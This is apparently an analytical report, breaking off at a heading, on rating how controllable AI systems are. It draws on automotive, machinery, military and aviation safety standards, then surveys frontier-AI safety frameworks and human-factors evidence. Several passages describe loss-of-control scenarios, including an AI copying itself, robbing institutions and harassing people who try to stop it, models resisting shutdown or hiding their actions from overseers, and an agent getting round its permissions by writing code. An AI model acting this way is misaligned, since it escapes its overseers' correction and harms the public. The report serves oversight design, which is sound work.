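The ratings do not change to the right of the Level 2 columns. A Level 2 car with a distracted driver gets the same ratings as a Level 5 car without a steering wheel. C3 covers every failure rate above 10%, so a fault that 11% of drivers fail to handle gets the same score as one that all drivers fail to handle. In a thousand occurrences, the first fault would lead to 110 harmful outcomes and the second to 1,000.

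The width of C3 matters little when choosing how carefully to build a car. C2, which runs from 1% to 10%, is just as wide in relative terms, and any C3 fault justifies the strictest level when S3 and E4 also apply. The width becomes a problem when someone uses the scale to rank highly autonomous systems, because nearly all of them fall in C3. If operators can stop one AI agent half the time and can never stop another, the second has about twice the expected loss (ignoring losses when a stop works), but both get the same score.

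Two other features of the scale make this worse for AI. Severity also has a ceiling, since S3 covers both one death and a thousand. A car crash is over in seconds, but an agent that nobody can stop may do harm for days, and C3 has no measure of how long the harm lasts. An assessor who uses these classes for AI should therefore also record the estimated probability of failure and the time to stop.

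The C3 convention also places a burden on existing vehicle parts. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that these parts must meet stricter requirements than their designers planned for once no driver is there to compensate for a fault. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, add that this happens even to parts that contribute nothing to the automation and fail in the same ways as before. Their makers can accept the worst-case score or use another method and no longer conform to the standard. Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability for vehicles without human intervention, but they warn that a careless one could introduce new risks. ISO lists the 2018 edition as due for revision, so the definition may change.

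Shinde and colleagues propose scoring the vehicle's own backup instead of the absent driver. Their measure, transferability, is the ability to hand over from the main driving system to a fallback that brings the vehicle to a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. It has four classes, from T0 (a seamless, fully redundant handover) to T3 (no achievable fallback). Anyone claiming a class must report how long the system took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the safe state, where the vehicle stopped, and how often the manoeuvre succeeded. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for that success rate, so a few successful trials are not enough for a good score.

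They also compare the class that the design promises with the class that tests support in a particular setting:

gap = achievable class − designed class.

Suppose a manufacturer claims a T0 fallback for a driverless car, which is to pull over onto the hard shoulder. If parked vehicles block the shoulder and tests there support only T2, the gap is 2, and Shinde and colleagues would reject the claim for that setting unless the manufacturer changes the design or keeps the car off such roads. Assessors of AI agents could make the same comparison, for instance when a shutdown procedure works in the test environment but not on a customer's servers. But the classes are only a proposal, and T3 also has no lower limit, so the underlying success rate is more informative than the class.

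ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards caused by malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A trading agent that follows its instructions exactly and bankrupts its owner has not malfunctioned. The C classes therefore suit AI systems with a recognisable fault, a known group of people who can respond, and enough similar trials to measure how many of those people succeed. An AI-controlled infusion pump with nurses nearby might qualify, but a single score would not suit a general-purpose agent that thousands of companies use in different ways.

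### Avoiding harm from machines

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 includes a simpler way to give credit for avoiding harm, called a risk graph. This is a branching diagram in which each answer leads to the next branch and the last branch gives the required safety level. One branch covers whether people could avoid the hazardous event, and it has only two answers: possible under certain conditions, or almost impossible. To choose between them, engineers consider whether skilled people supervise the process, how quickly the danger develops, how easily people can recognise it and whether they can get away.

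ISO 13849, which covers machinery control systems, has a similar diagram. Engineers decide whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether avoiding the harm is possible (P1) or scarcely possible (P2). These choices determine the required performance level, from a to e. If a robot arm could seriously injure workers who are often near it, P1 leads to level d and P2 to level e. Slowing the arm so that people can step back could justify P1.

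A risk graph allows only two answers, so it separates highly autonomous systems even less well than the C classes do. But it is no more precise than the evidence allows, which makes it a reasonable first screening for an AI system that controls a physical machine. It suits software agents badly, because the people they harm often don't know that anything is happening. For example, if company B's agent is about to delete a customer's record, the customer has no way to avoid the harm.

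IEC 61508 is also useful for AI because it sets numerical targets. According to Electronic Design, software certified to the standard's third level for continuous operation must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in 10 million per hour. This would be very hard to show for a large AI model, but it is more realistic for a simple, separate device that cuts the model's power or network connection. A rating that relies on such a device could require it to meet this target.

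### Detection scores

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working through the ways each part of a product could fail. In the version Brewer and colleagues describe, a team lists each function, its possible failures, their effects and their causes. The team rates the severity of each effect and the likelihood of each cause, identifies the controls that prevent or detect the failure, and rates how likely those controls are to detect it. Traditionally, the team gives each rating on a scale from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three, though multiplying them has its own problems. A detection rating of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to detect.

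Detection is different from controllability, though the two can look similar. In design analysis, detection usually concerns whether tests and reviews will find a fault before release. Companies A and B had the same deletion bug in their agents, so the same tests would have given both the same detection score, although only A could stop its agent. Even a score for detecting faults during operation would measure oversight rather than the ability to stop or correct the system.

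Detection scores suit the tests that developers run on an AI system before release and the monitors used afterwards. A monitor's score can feed into an estimate of q, along with a separate estimate of whether people can act on the alert. The benefit of a pre-release test belongs under likelihood, because fewer faults reach users. The ratings also require an actual design. Brewer and colleagues left out the likelihood and detection steps because they were studying a concept and had no data on its controls.

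### Degree of autonomy in weapons software

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers weapons and other military equipment. For hardware, it combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces the probability with a "software control category", because past data cannot show how likely a single software function is to fail. Van Eikema Hommes explains that the category reflects how autonomous the function is, how much authority it has over other equipment and whether it has redundant protection against faults.

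There are five categories, and the agent that removes duplicate customer records could fall into any of the first four, depending on what its owner lets it do:

1. **Autonomous.** The agent deletes records, and nobody can detect a mistake and intervene in time to prevent the accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The agent deletes records, but an independent safeguard or a person has time to intervene.
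3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The agent issues a deletion command, but someone or something else must complete it, and there are independent safeguards.
4. **Influential.** The agent produces a list of likely duplicates, and staff use it to decide what to delete.
5. **No safety impact.** The software has no control over anything that matters for safety and provides no safety-related information.

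Company B's agent belongs in category 1. Company A's agent is harder to place, because the engineer stopped it only after it had deleted 1,000 records. The agent belongs in category 2 if the accident to prevent is the loss of the whole database, but in category 1 if losing 1,000 records is already unacceptable, so an assessor has to define the accident before choosing the category.

The standard combines the category with severity to decide how thoroughly developers must analyse and test the software. For a catastrophic accident, categories 1 and 2 both require the most thorough treatment, so the chance to intervene does not reduce the work required. At the next severity level down, category 2 requires one level less than category 1. This scale therefore also merges its top two categories, but only for catastrophic accidents.

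Semi-autonomous software should not get much credit for controllability. Van Eikema Hommes warns that it is not necessarily less risky than fully autonomous software, and cites aviation cases where pilots were confused about what the automation was doing. Claims of redundancy also need checking, because it can be very hard to show early in a project that two safeguards are independent. For example, requiring a second AI model to approve an agent's actions adds little protection if both models have learned the same mistake.

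Of the four designs, software control categories suit a new AI agent best. An assessor can determine much of the agent's authority from its permissions before it first runs, and can rate each function separately, so that reading files, deleting records and sending payments get different categories. But permissions may understate what the agent can do. An agent allowed to write and run code might find a way to delete records without calling the deletion function, and its category should then reflect its actual access.

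Aviation has a stricter precedent for cases where an assessor can show neither a measured success rate for interventions nor a firm limit on the system's authority. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, bases the required level of care only on how bad the consequences of a software error would be, so under that approach a stop button would not lower the rating.

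## Controllability in risk scales and rules for advanced AI

People who write rules for advanced AI often mention control, but few score it as car engineers do. AI companies usually set their thresholds by what a model can do, then consider whether anyone could stop it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) has the nearest thing to a controllability scale, a plot of disasters from the literature by severity and persistence.

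### How Apollo Research built its scale

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They then dropped every scenario whose outcome was too vague to put a monetary value on, which left 12. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, theft, economic disruption and manipulation.

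Each scenario needed a price, which affected the selection. Extinction is unusually easy to price, as the team points out, so it may be over-represented. The team also left out the gradual loss of human influence over society because its outcome is very uncertain. They did not estimate the likelihood of any scenario.

Severity on this scale means how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence means how hard it is to stop both the system and the process it has started. Stix and colleagues divide the chart into three bands:

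- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain, such as a shopping agent that buys something without asking.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

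Stix and colleagues borrowed the line between Deviation and Bounded from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided which events matter nationally. The agencies set the threshold at $1 billion in losses (about $1.4 billion after inflation) for cyberattacks on data, but at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI agent attacked a power grid and did $500 million of damage, it would be a national event under the agencies' infrastructure threshold but a Deviation on Apollo's scale. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is exact.

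An event counts as Strict, the top band, only if no future action would let society recover. An assessor placing a scenario in this band therefore has to consider whether the harm could be reversed, which persistence does not cover, as well as whether it could be interrupted.

### Turning dollars into scores

Both axes run from 0 to 100, and the score depends only on the estimated economic damage:

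score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14).

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly the value the team puts on human extinction, scores 100. An event at the $1.4 billion boundary scores 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62. A $30 billion event scores 100 × 10.48 / 14.74, or about 71. The $30 billion event is about 21 times as costly and scores nine points higher.

Every tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points, so the scores are easy to misread. A score of 40 corresponds to about $790,000 in damage and a score of 80 to about $620 billion. The table applies the formula to six outcomes that Stix and colleagues priced.

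| Outcome | Basis of the estimate | Estimated loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and robs financial institutions | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if 1% more US adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause blackouts in the US and EU | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
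| AI-directed weapons start a conflict between the US and China | A fall of 1–10% in world output | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus | 25–35% of people die, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | Average of total world wealth and an earlier published estimate | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The pandemic and extinction are only four points apart because the estimates put extinction at about 4.5 times as bad as losing roughly 30% of humanity. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors will reject that ratio.

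The report is also inconsistent about the range of the plotted scenarios. A footnote gives it as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but the appendix lists the robbery at $3 billion and the email assistant at $6.32 billion. This weakens the team's inference that "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold, which they base on every plotted scenario lying above it. The robbery is still above the threshold, but only by a factor of about two, whereas a $30 billion event would exceed it by a factor of about 21. The inference was doubtful anyway. People who write AI scenarios tend to write about disasters, so the lack of small ones reflects their interests more than where loss of control begins.

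### One estimate for both axes

Stix and colleagues used one dollar figure for both axes because the scenarios rarely describe in detail how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They also argue that harm which takes longer to interrupt usually costs more, and cite research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. They accept that the two quantities can differ, but consider them "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios they plotted.

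Two of those scenarios suggest otherwise. In the robbery, the AI system runs illicit copies of itself, and anyone who tries to stop it has their bank account emptied and is harassed online. The robbery sounds very hard to interrupt, but it has the lowest persistence score of the 12 scenarios because the system stole only $3 billion. The email scenario has the second-lowest persistence score, even though it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern.

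The blackout estimate accounts for duration, but the team had to assume how long the blackout would last. If full power returned after one month instead of three, the estimated loss would fall by two-thirds, to about $750 billion. The score would drop only from 84 to 81, and it would drop on both axes, so the chart would show the event as both less severe and shorter.

The report's practical advice depends much less on these numbers. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let a system cause loss of control, so Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people use a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. In one of their examples, an assistant that manages an email inbox does not need permission to delete messages, because archiving them clears the inbox just as well and lets the user recover them. This approach makes controllability a condition of deployment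 that can be applied without a dollar estimate.

The *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a different scale, with five severity levels for loss of control based on how incidents tend to develop. Warning signs may appear first in controlled research, then in systems that people use, and eventually across society. The levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to act. Spread is easier to observe than persistence, but the two are different, since one software update may remove a fault from a million copies of a product.

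### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code must assess these four risks for every model it covers. They must also look for other systemic risks, considering a list of characteristics in the Code. Two of these characteristics concern controllability. "High velocity" means that a risk can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than people can mitigate it. "Difficult or impossible to reverse" means that the harm would be permanent or take extraordinary effort to put right.

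The Code sets no numerical threshold for either characteristic, such as how many hours count as fast. No single figure would suit every company, because a harm that takes a day to unfold is fast for a company whose staff need two days to respond but slow for one that can halt a model in a minute. When the meaning of these provisions is in doubt, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* directs signatories back to the probability and severity of harm, so controllability does not count as a separate factor.

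A company can set its own threshold for controllability. Each signatory has to define tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must then decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. A company could define a tier for models that its staff cannot reliably shut down within an hour, but it is not required to use that measure.

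The Code's definition of loss of control, read literally, covers even the deleted production database. Stix and colleagues argue that the Commission probably did not intend this, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading fits the Code's purpose better than the literal one, but a company that applied it too readily could dismiss a series of small failures with the same cause.

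### Article 7 of the AI Act

The AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, for which companies face extra obligations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, the European Commission can add a use to this list if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. The Commission has to take eleven criteria into account, and three of them are forms of controllability:

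- how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override a decision that may lead to harm;
- how far the people affected depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out;
- whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available.

The question about opting out concerns the possible victims rather than the operator, like the machine-safety question of whether a worker can get away from a robot arm. The word "corrigible" here describes an outcome that people can reverse, whereas in AI research it describes a system that accepts correction.

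The reversibility criterion has an exception that removes most of its effect. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, even if the technical means to reverse them exist. The Commission can only add a use that threatens one of those three things, so the exception covers almost every harm it would consider.

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses a family emergency housing. A caseworker could reverse the decision in a minute and pay any money owed. But if the refusal damaged the family's health or violated their rights, the Commission still could not treat the outcome as easily reversible. This exception is reasonable for the family, since correcting the record does not undo the nights they spent without a home. It also stops companies from using an appeals process to argue that a dangerous system is low-risk. The exception loses some detail because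 it puts a week without housing and a permanent injury in the same class, but the Commission can still distinguish between them under a separate criterion, the extent of the harm.

Under Article 7, controllability is one factor in a yes-or-no decision about a whole category of use. The article sets no weights for the criteria, so controllability is not a score or a threshold. The Commission must apply the same criteria when it considers removing a use from the list. The provision takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

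### OpenAI and harms that nobody can remedy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses controllability to decide which risks to track. The company tracks an ability, such as skill in biology or hacking, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe and new, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel its effects immediately or have no feasible way to remedy them.

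Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage of $100 billion would score 75 on Apollo's scale, so the robbery and the email assistant would both fall well short of severe harm.

The criterion has no category between harms that people can remedy and harms they cannot. If a remedy for a slow $300 billion harm works half the time, the expected loss is still $150 billion, but someone could argue that the harm does not qualify because a feasible remedy exists.

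Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria. In the first version of the framework, a model reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical reason for the exclusion, the requirement that harms be instantaneous or irremediable.

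In his review, Mowshowitz accepts that a harm people can deal with after it starts is a weaker candidate for this kind of framework. But he points out that people may be unable to undo mass persuasion, because those it has persuaded will not want to. This is a good objection, because the judgement that people can intervene comes before any measurement. If that judgement is wrong, the company may never collect the evidence that would correct it. It would be safer to track the risk and lower its rating if there is evidence that a remedy works.

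For the abilities it does track, OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. Both thresholds are based on what a model can do. The ability to stop or contain the model matters when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough, so controllability is a condition of going ahead at that stage.

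The framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past monitoring and other restrictions, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. However, it lists resistance to shutdown only in a secondary group of "research categories", as part of a model's ability to survive and copy itself. OpenAI set no threshold for it in the April 2025 text because it considered its account of how the harm would happen too immature.

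That text is under revision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that new monitoring of OpenAI's models added about 20% in computing overhead, a direct example of what ISO/IEC call the cost of control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two reasons for stronger safeguards: the security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

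On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the top rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards it required for release. So a model with the top rating could still be released, depending on what the company could do to monitor and restrain it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a similar condition for training. Developers would have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes.

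OpenAI also measures part of the time needed to stop a system, though outside the framework. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, so an assessor cannot use it as the total time to stop.

The EU rules have led OpenAI to cover risks that its own criteria left out. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document in May to show how it meets legal requirements, and the document covers both loss of control and harmful manipulation.

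### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Because the definition assumes no safeguards, a good shutdown procedure cannot keep a model below a critical level. It can only help Google argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

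This arrangement makes double counting less likely because the level records the danger without intervention, while the decision about release takes intervention into account. A dangerous model is also still rated as dangerous when its safeguards are excellent, which is useful if the safeguards later fail.

Google has a critical level for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. It covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company was testing for this in studies with human participants. Google tracks the risk before settling whether anyone could remedy it, so it avoids the problem with OpenAI's entry criterion.

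Version 3.1 also added a lower class of "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One of the two levels in this class, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", covers abilities that could help a model work around human control unnoticed. Unlike the other level, which covers weapons, it does not describe a particular kind of damage. These abilities can make estimates for other risks too optimistic, because people will take longer to detect a problem if a model can hide what it is doing. An assessor should therefore raise every estimate of the time to stop and recheck the other ratings, even if the direct harm looks modest.

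Google DeepMind (2025) says its Frontier Safety Framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement, with limited external accountability, to decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic at first linked decisions to ratings more strictly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. This commitment would have limited the number of dangerous models but would not have made any existing model easier to stop.

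Anthropic (2026) announced a substantial rewrite of its safety policy in February. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It is organised around a safety roadmap and published Risk Reports, provides for external review, and has notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. Controllability is therefore part of a written argument. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can explain why staff would be able to stop a particular model in more detail than a score could give, and an external reviewer can challenge the explanation. However, two reports may describe control in ways that are hard to compare.

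### National schemes

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in how much harm the agent could do, and recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Controllability is therefore both a factor in the assessment and a recommended condition of deployment. Under this guidance, the agent that removes duplicate customer records could mark records freely but would need someone's approval to delete them permanently. The guidance applies to single actions, which suits agents well because only one of an agent's hundreds of steps may be impossible to undo, while the rest are harmless.

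China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version appeared in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. It proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it, but not by how controllable it is. Intelligence may be a rough substitute for controllability, since a more capable system might be harder to stop. But it would not separate companies A and B, whose agents were equally intelligent and differed only in whether anyone could revoke the password.

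Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI models must identify, respond to and report. This requires developers to act after something has gone wrong, but does not help anyone rate a risk beforehand.

### The schemes compared

Few of the schemes specify who must be able to intervene, so an assessor who borrows from one usually has to add this.

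| Scheme | What is rated | Who must be able to intervene | Unit | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo scale (Stix and colleagues) | Severity and persistence of a scenario | Not specified | 0–100, from dollars of damage | None fixed; helps to set priorities |
| Institute for Security and Technology | How far loss-of-control incidents have developed | Not specified | Five levels | Guides when policymakers should act |
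| EU Code of Practice (European Commission) | Systemic risks from a model | "Humans", not further specified | Tiers that each company defines | Company must add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Article 7 (EU AI Act) | A category of use | A person who can override decisions; affected people who can opt out | None; eleven unweighted criteria | Commission adds the use to the high-risk list or removes it |
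| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | A model's abilities, if the harm is instantaneous or irremediable | Not specified for remedies; OpenAI for safeguards | High and Critical | Safeguards before release, or already during development |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google) | A model's abilities without safeguards | Mainly Google | Tracked and critical levels | Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
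| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Risks described in a written report | Mainly Anthropic | None; a written argument | Informs the company's decisions and external review |
| Singapore's framework for agents | An agent's possible actions | The organisation using the agent | None; a list of factors | Human approval before irreversible actions |
| China's governance framework | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | People in general | Risk grades | Safeguards according to the grade |
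| California's Senate Bill 53 | Incidents that have happened | The developer | None | Developer must respond and report |

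## Estimating whether people will notice and act in time

Before anyone can stop a system, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, decide that it justifies a stop, and act. An assessor can estimate how likely this is and how long it will take by asking five questions:

- **Who is watching?** The answer should give a person and their hours, because "the team" may turn out to be nobody at three in the morning.
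- **What will they see?** This includes every other alarm that the same fault sets off.
- **How long will recognition take?** The clock starts when the harm starts, which may be well before the first alert.
- **Do they have authority and practice?** Someone who must first phone a manager, or who has never stopped the system before, will be slower.
- **What else demands their attention?** A person who watches four agents gives each of them less attention than a person who watches one.

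The steps multiply. If people notice in time nine times in ten, then decide to stop nine times in ten, then carry out the stop correctly nine times in ten, all three go right only 73% of the time. The answers also change over the week. Suppose company A's agent runs around the clock but an engineer is at a desk for only 40 of the 168 hours. If people would act in time 95% of the time during those hours and 50% of the time otherwise, the overall chance is

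(40 × 0.95 + 128 × 0.50) / 168 = 0.61.

An assessor who interviewed only the day shift would have put the chance that people notice and act in time at 0.95. Sometimes nobody is looking. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of its 737 MAX airliner shows that estimates of whether people will notice and act in time can be badly wrong, even when experienced engineers make them and a regulator accepts them.

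The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. A falsely high reading would make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. Pilots could reverse the movement with the ordinary trim switches, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later. To disable it, they had to use two separate cutout switches.

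Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explains that this rating depended on a timely response from the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the problem, would need no exceptional skill or strength, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that they would follow the procedure they had memorised for a "runaway stabilizer", a known fault in which the stabilizer moves by itself. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A "major" rating did not require the design to include a backup such as a second sensor.

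Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers created the fault by moving the stabilizer directly. The pilots saw a wheel turn beside them, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. The tests did not include the alarms that a failed sensor sets off in a real aircraft, where the column also shakes to warn of a stall and messages warn that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

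A Lion Air crew encountered the real fault in October 2018. After several activations, the captain switched the system off with the cutout switches, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost at once, so the captain switched the system off again, and the crew landed safely. On 29 October, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. They used the trim switches to counter more than 20 activations in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

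On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same combination of a false reading and multiple alarms. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the nose was already too low and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll to 346. The NTSB found that the three crews had responded in different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed.

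Boeing had contrary evidence years earlier. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a November 2012 email about two pilots in simulator tests. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer who wrote the email asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the fault quickly enough. Six internal documents repeated the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

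This test took place in a tightening turn, whereas the "major" rating covered normal flight. Two pilots are also too few to measure a failure rate, since one slow response in two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. But that uncertainty was a reason to test more pilots, not to assume that crews would respond at once.

An international panel of aviation authorities, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no studies to support the figures in the FAA's guidance for how long pilots take to recognise a fault and react. The committee also cites the conclusion of a 2016 doctoral dissertation that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

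Most 737 MAX pilots could not have recognised MCAS by name, because Boeing had asked the FAA to approve removing it from their manual. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision telling crews to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off. The order did not mention MCAS or require training. Airlines received it four months before the Ethiopian crash, so an assessor should not treat a written instruction as evidence that people can carry it out in an emergency.

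The FAA (2020) eventually required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. Boeing's new software compares both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also received new procedures and more training. An assessor who doubts that people will react in time can ask for a similar change to an AI agent. For example, if the agent has to pause for approval after every 500 deletions, the company loses 500 records instead of a million when an engineer is slow to respond.

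### Practised and unfamiliar responses

Drivers can react much faster than the pilots did, but only in some situations. Ellims and Monkhouse examined how to assign the ISO 26262 controllability classes, working on electric motors built into a car's wheels. When one of these motors fails, the car pulls to one side, much as it does in a gust of wind. In 89 trials with deliberate faults in a test car, drivers made reflex steering corrections within about half a second, and their reaction times did not differ significantly when the faults were larger.

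Braking is much less consistent. Research that Ellims and Monkhouse cite found reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and many drivers in emergencies do not brake at all. Ellims and Monkhouse attribute the difference to learning. Drivers correct small sideways drifts all the time, so a failed wheel motor triggers a correction they already make without thinking. When people have no learnt response, they must first work out what is happening. One of the two engineers took at least a second to understand a flashing amber emergency-stop signal on first seeing one.

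Practice can also produce the wrong response. An inexperienced driver whose front wheels lose their grip on ice may turn the steering wheel further, which makes the problem worse. People also learn a response together with the signal for it. The 737 MAX pilots had memorised a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, amid alarms that seemed unrelated.

Almost nobody can stop an AI agent by reflex. An engineer who revokes passwords every week might do it in a minute, but a colleague who has only read the instructions may need that long just to find them. Two of the questions that Ellims and Monkhouse suggest for cars are useful here: will the failure be obvious, and will the right response require thought? A subtly wrong database edit is not obvious, and responding correctly requires thought, so an assessor should expect a slow response even from a skilled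 person.

### Automation bias

Recognizing a problem is even harder when the machine's answer is plausible. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

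| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the experimenters simulated the AI system.

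Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice from an AI system. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%.

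Both groups in that experiment were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Staff who distrust an AI monitor may therefore ignore a correct warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If stopping an agent means filling in a form and explaining a missed deadline, some people will decide that its strange behaviour is probably fine.

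### People approving an agent's actions

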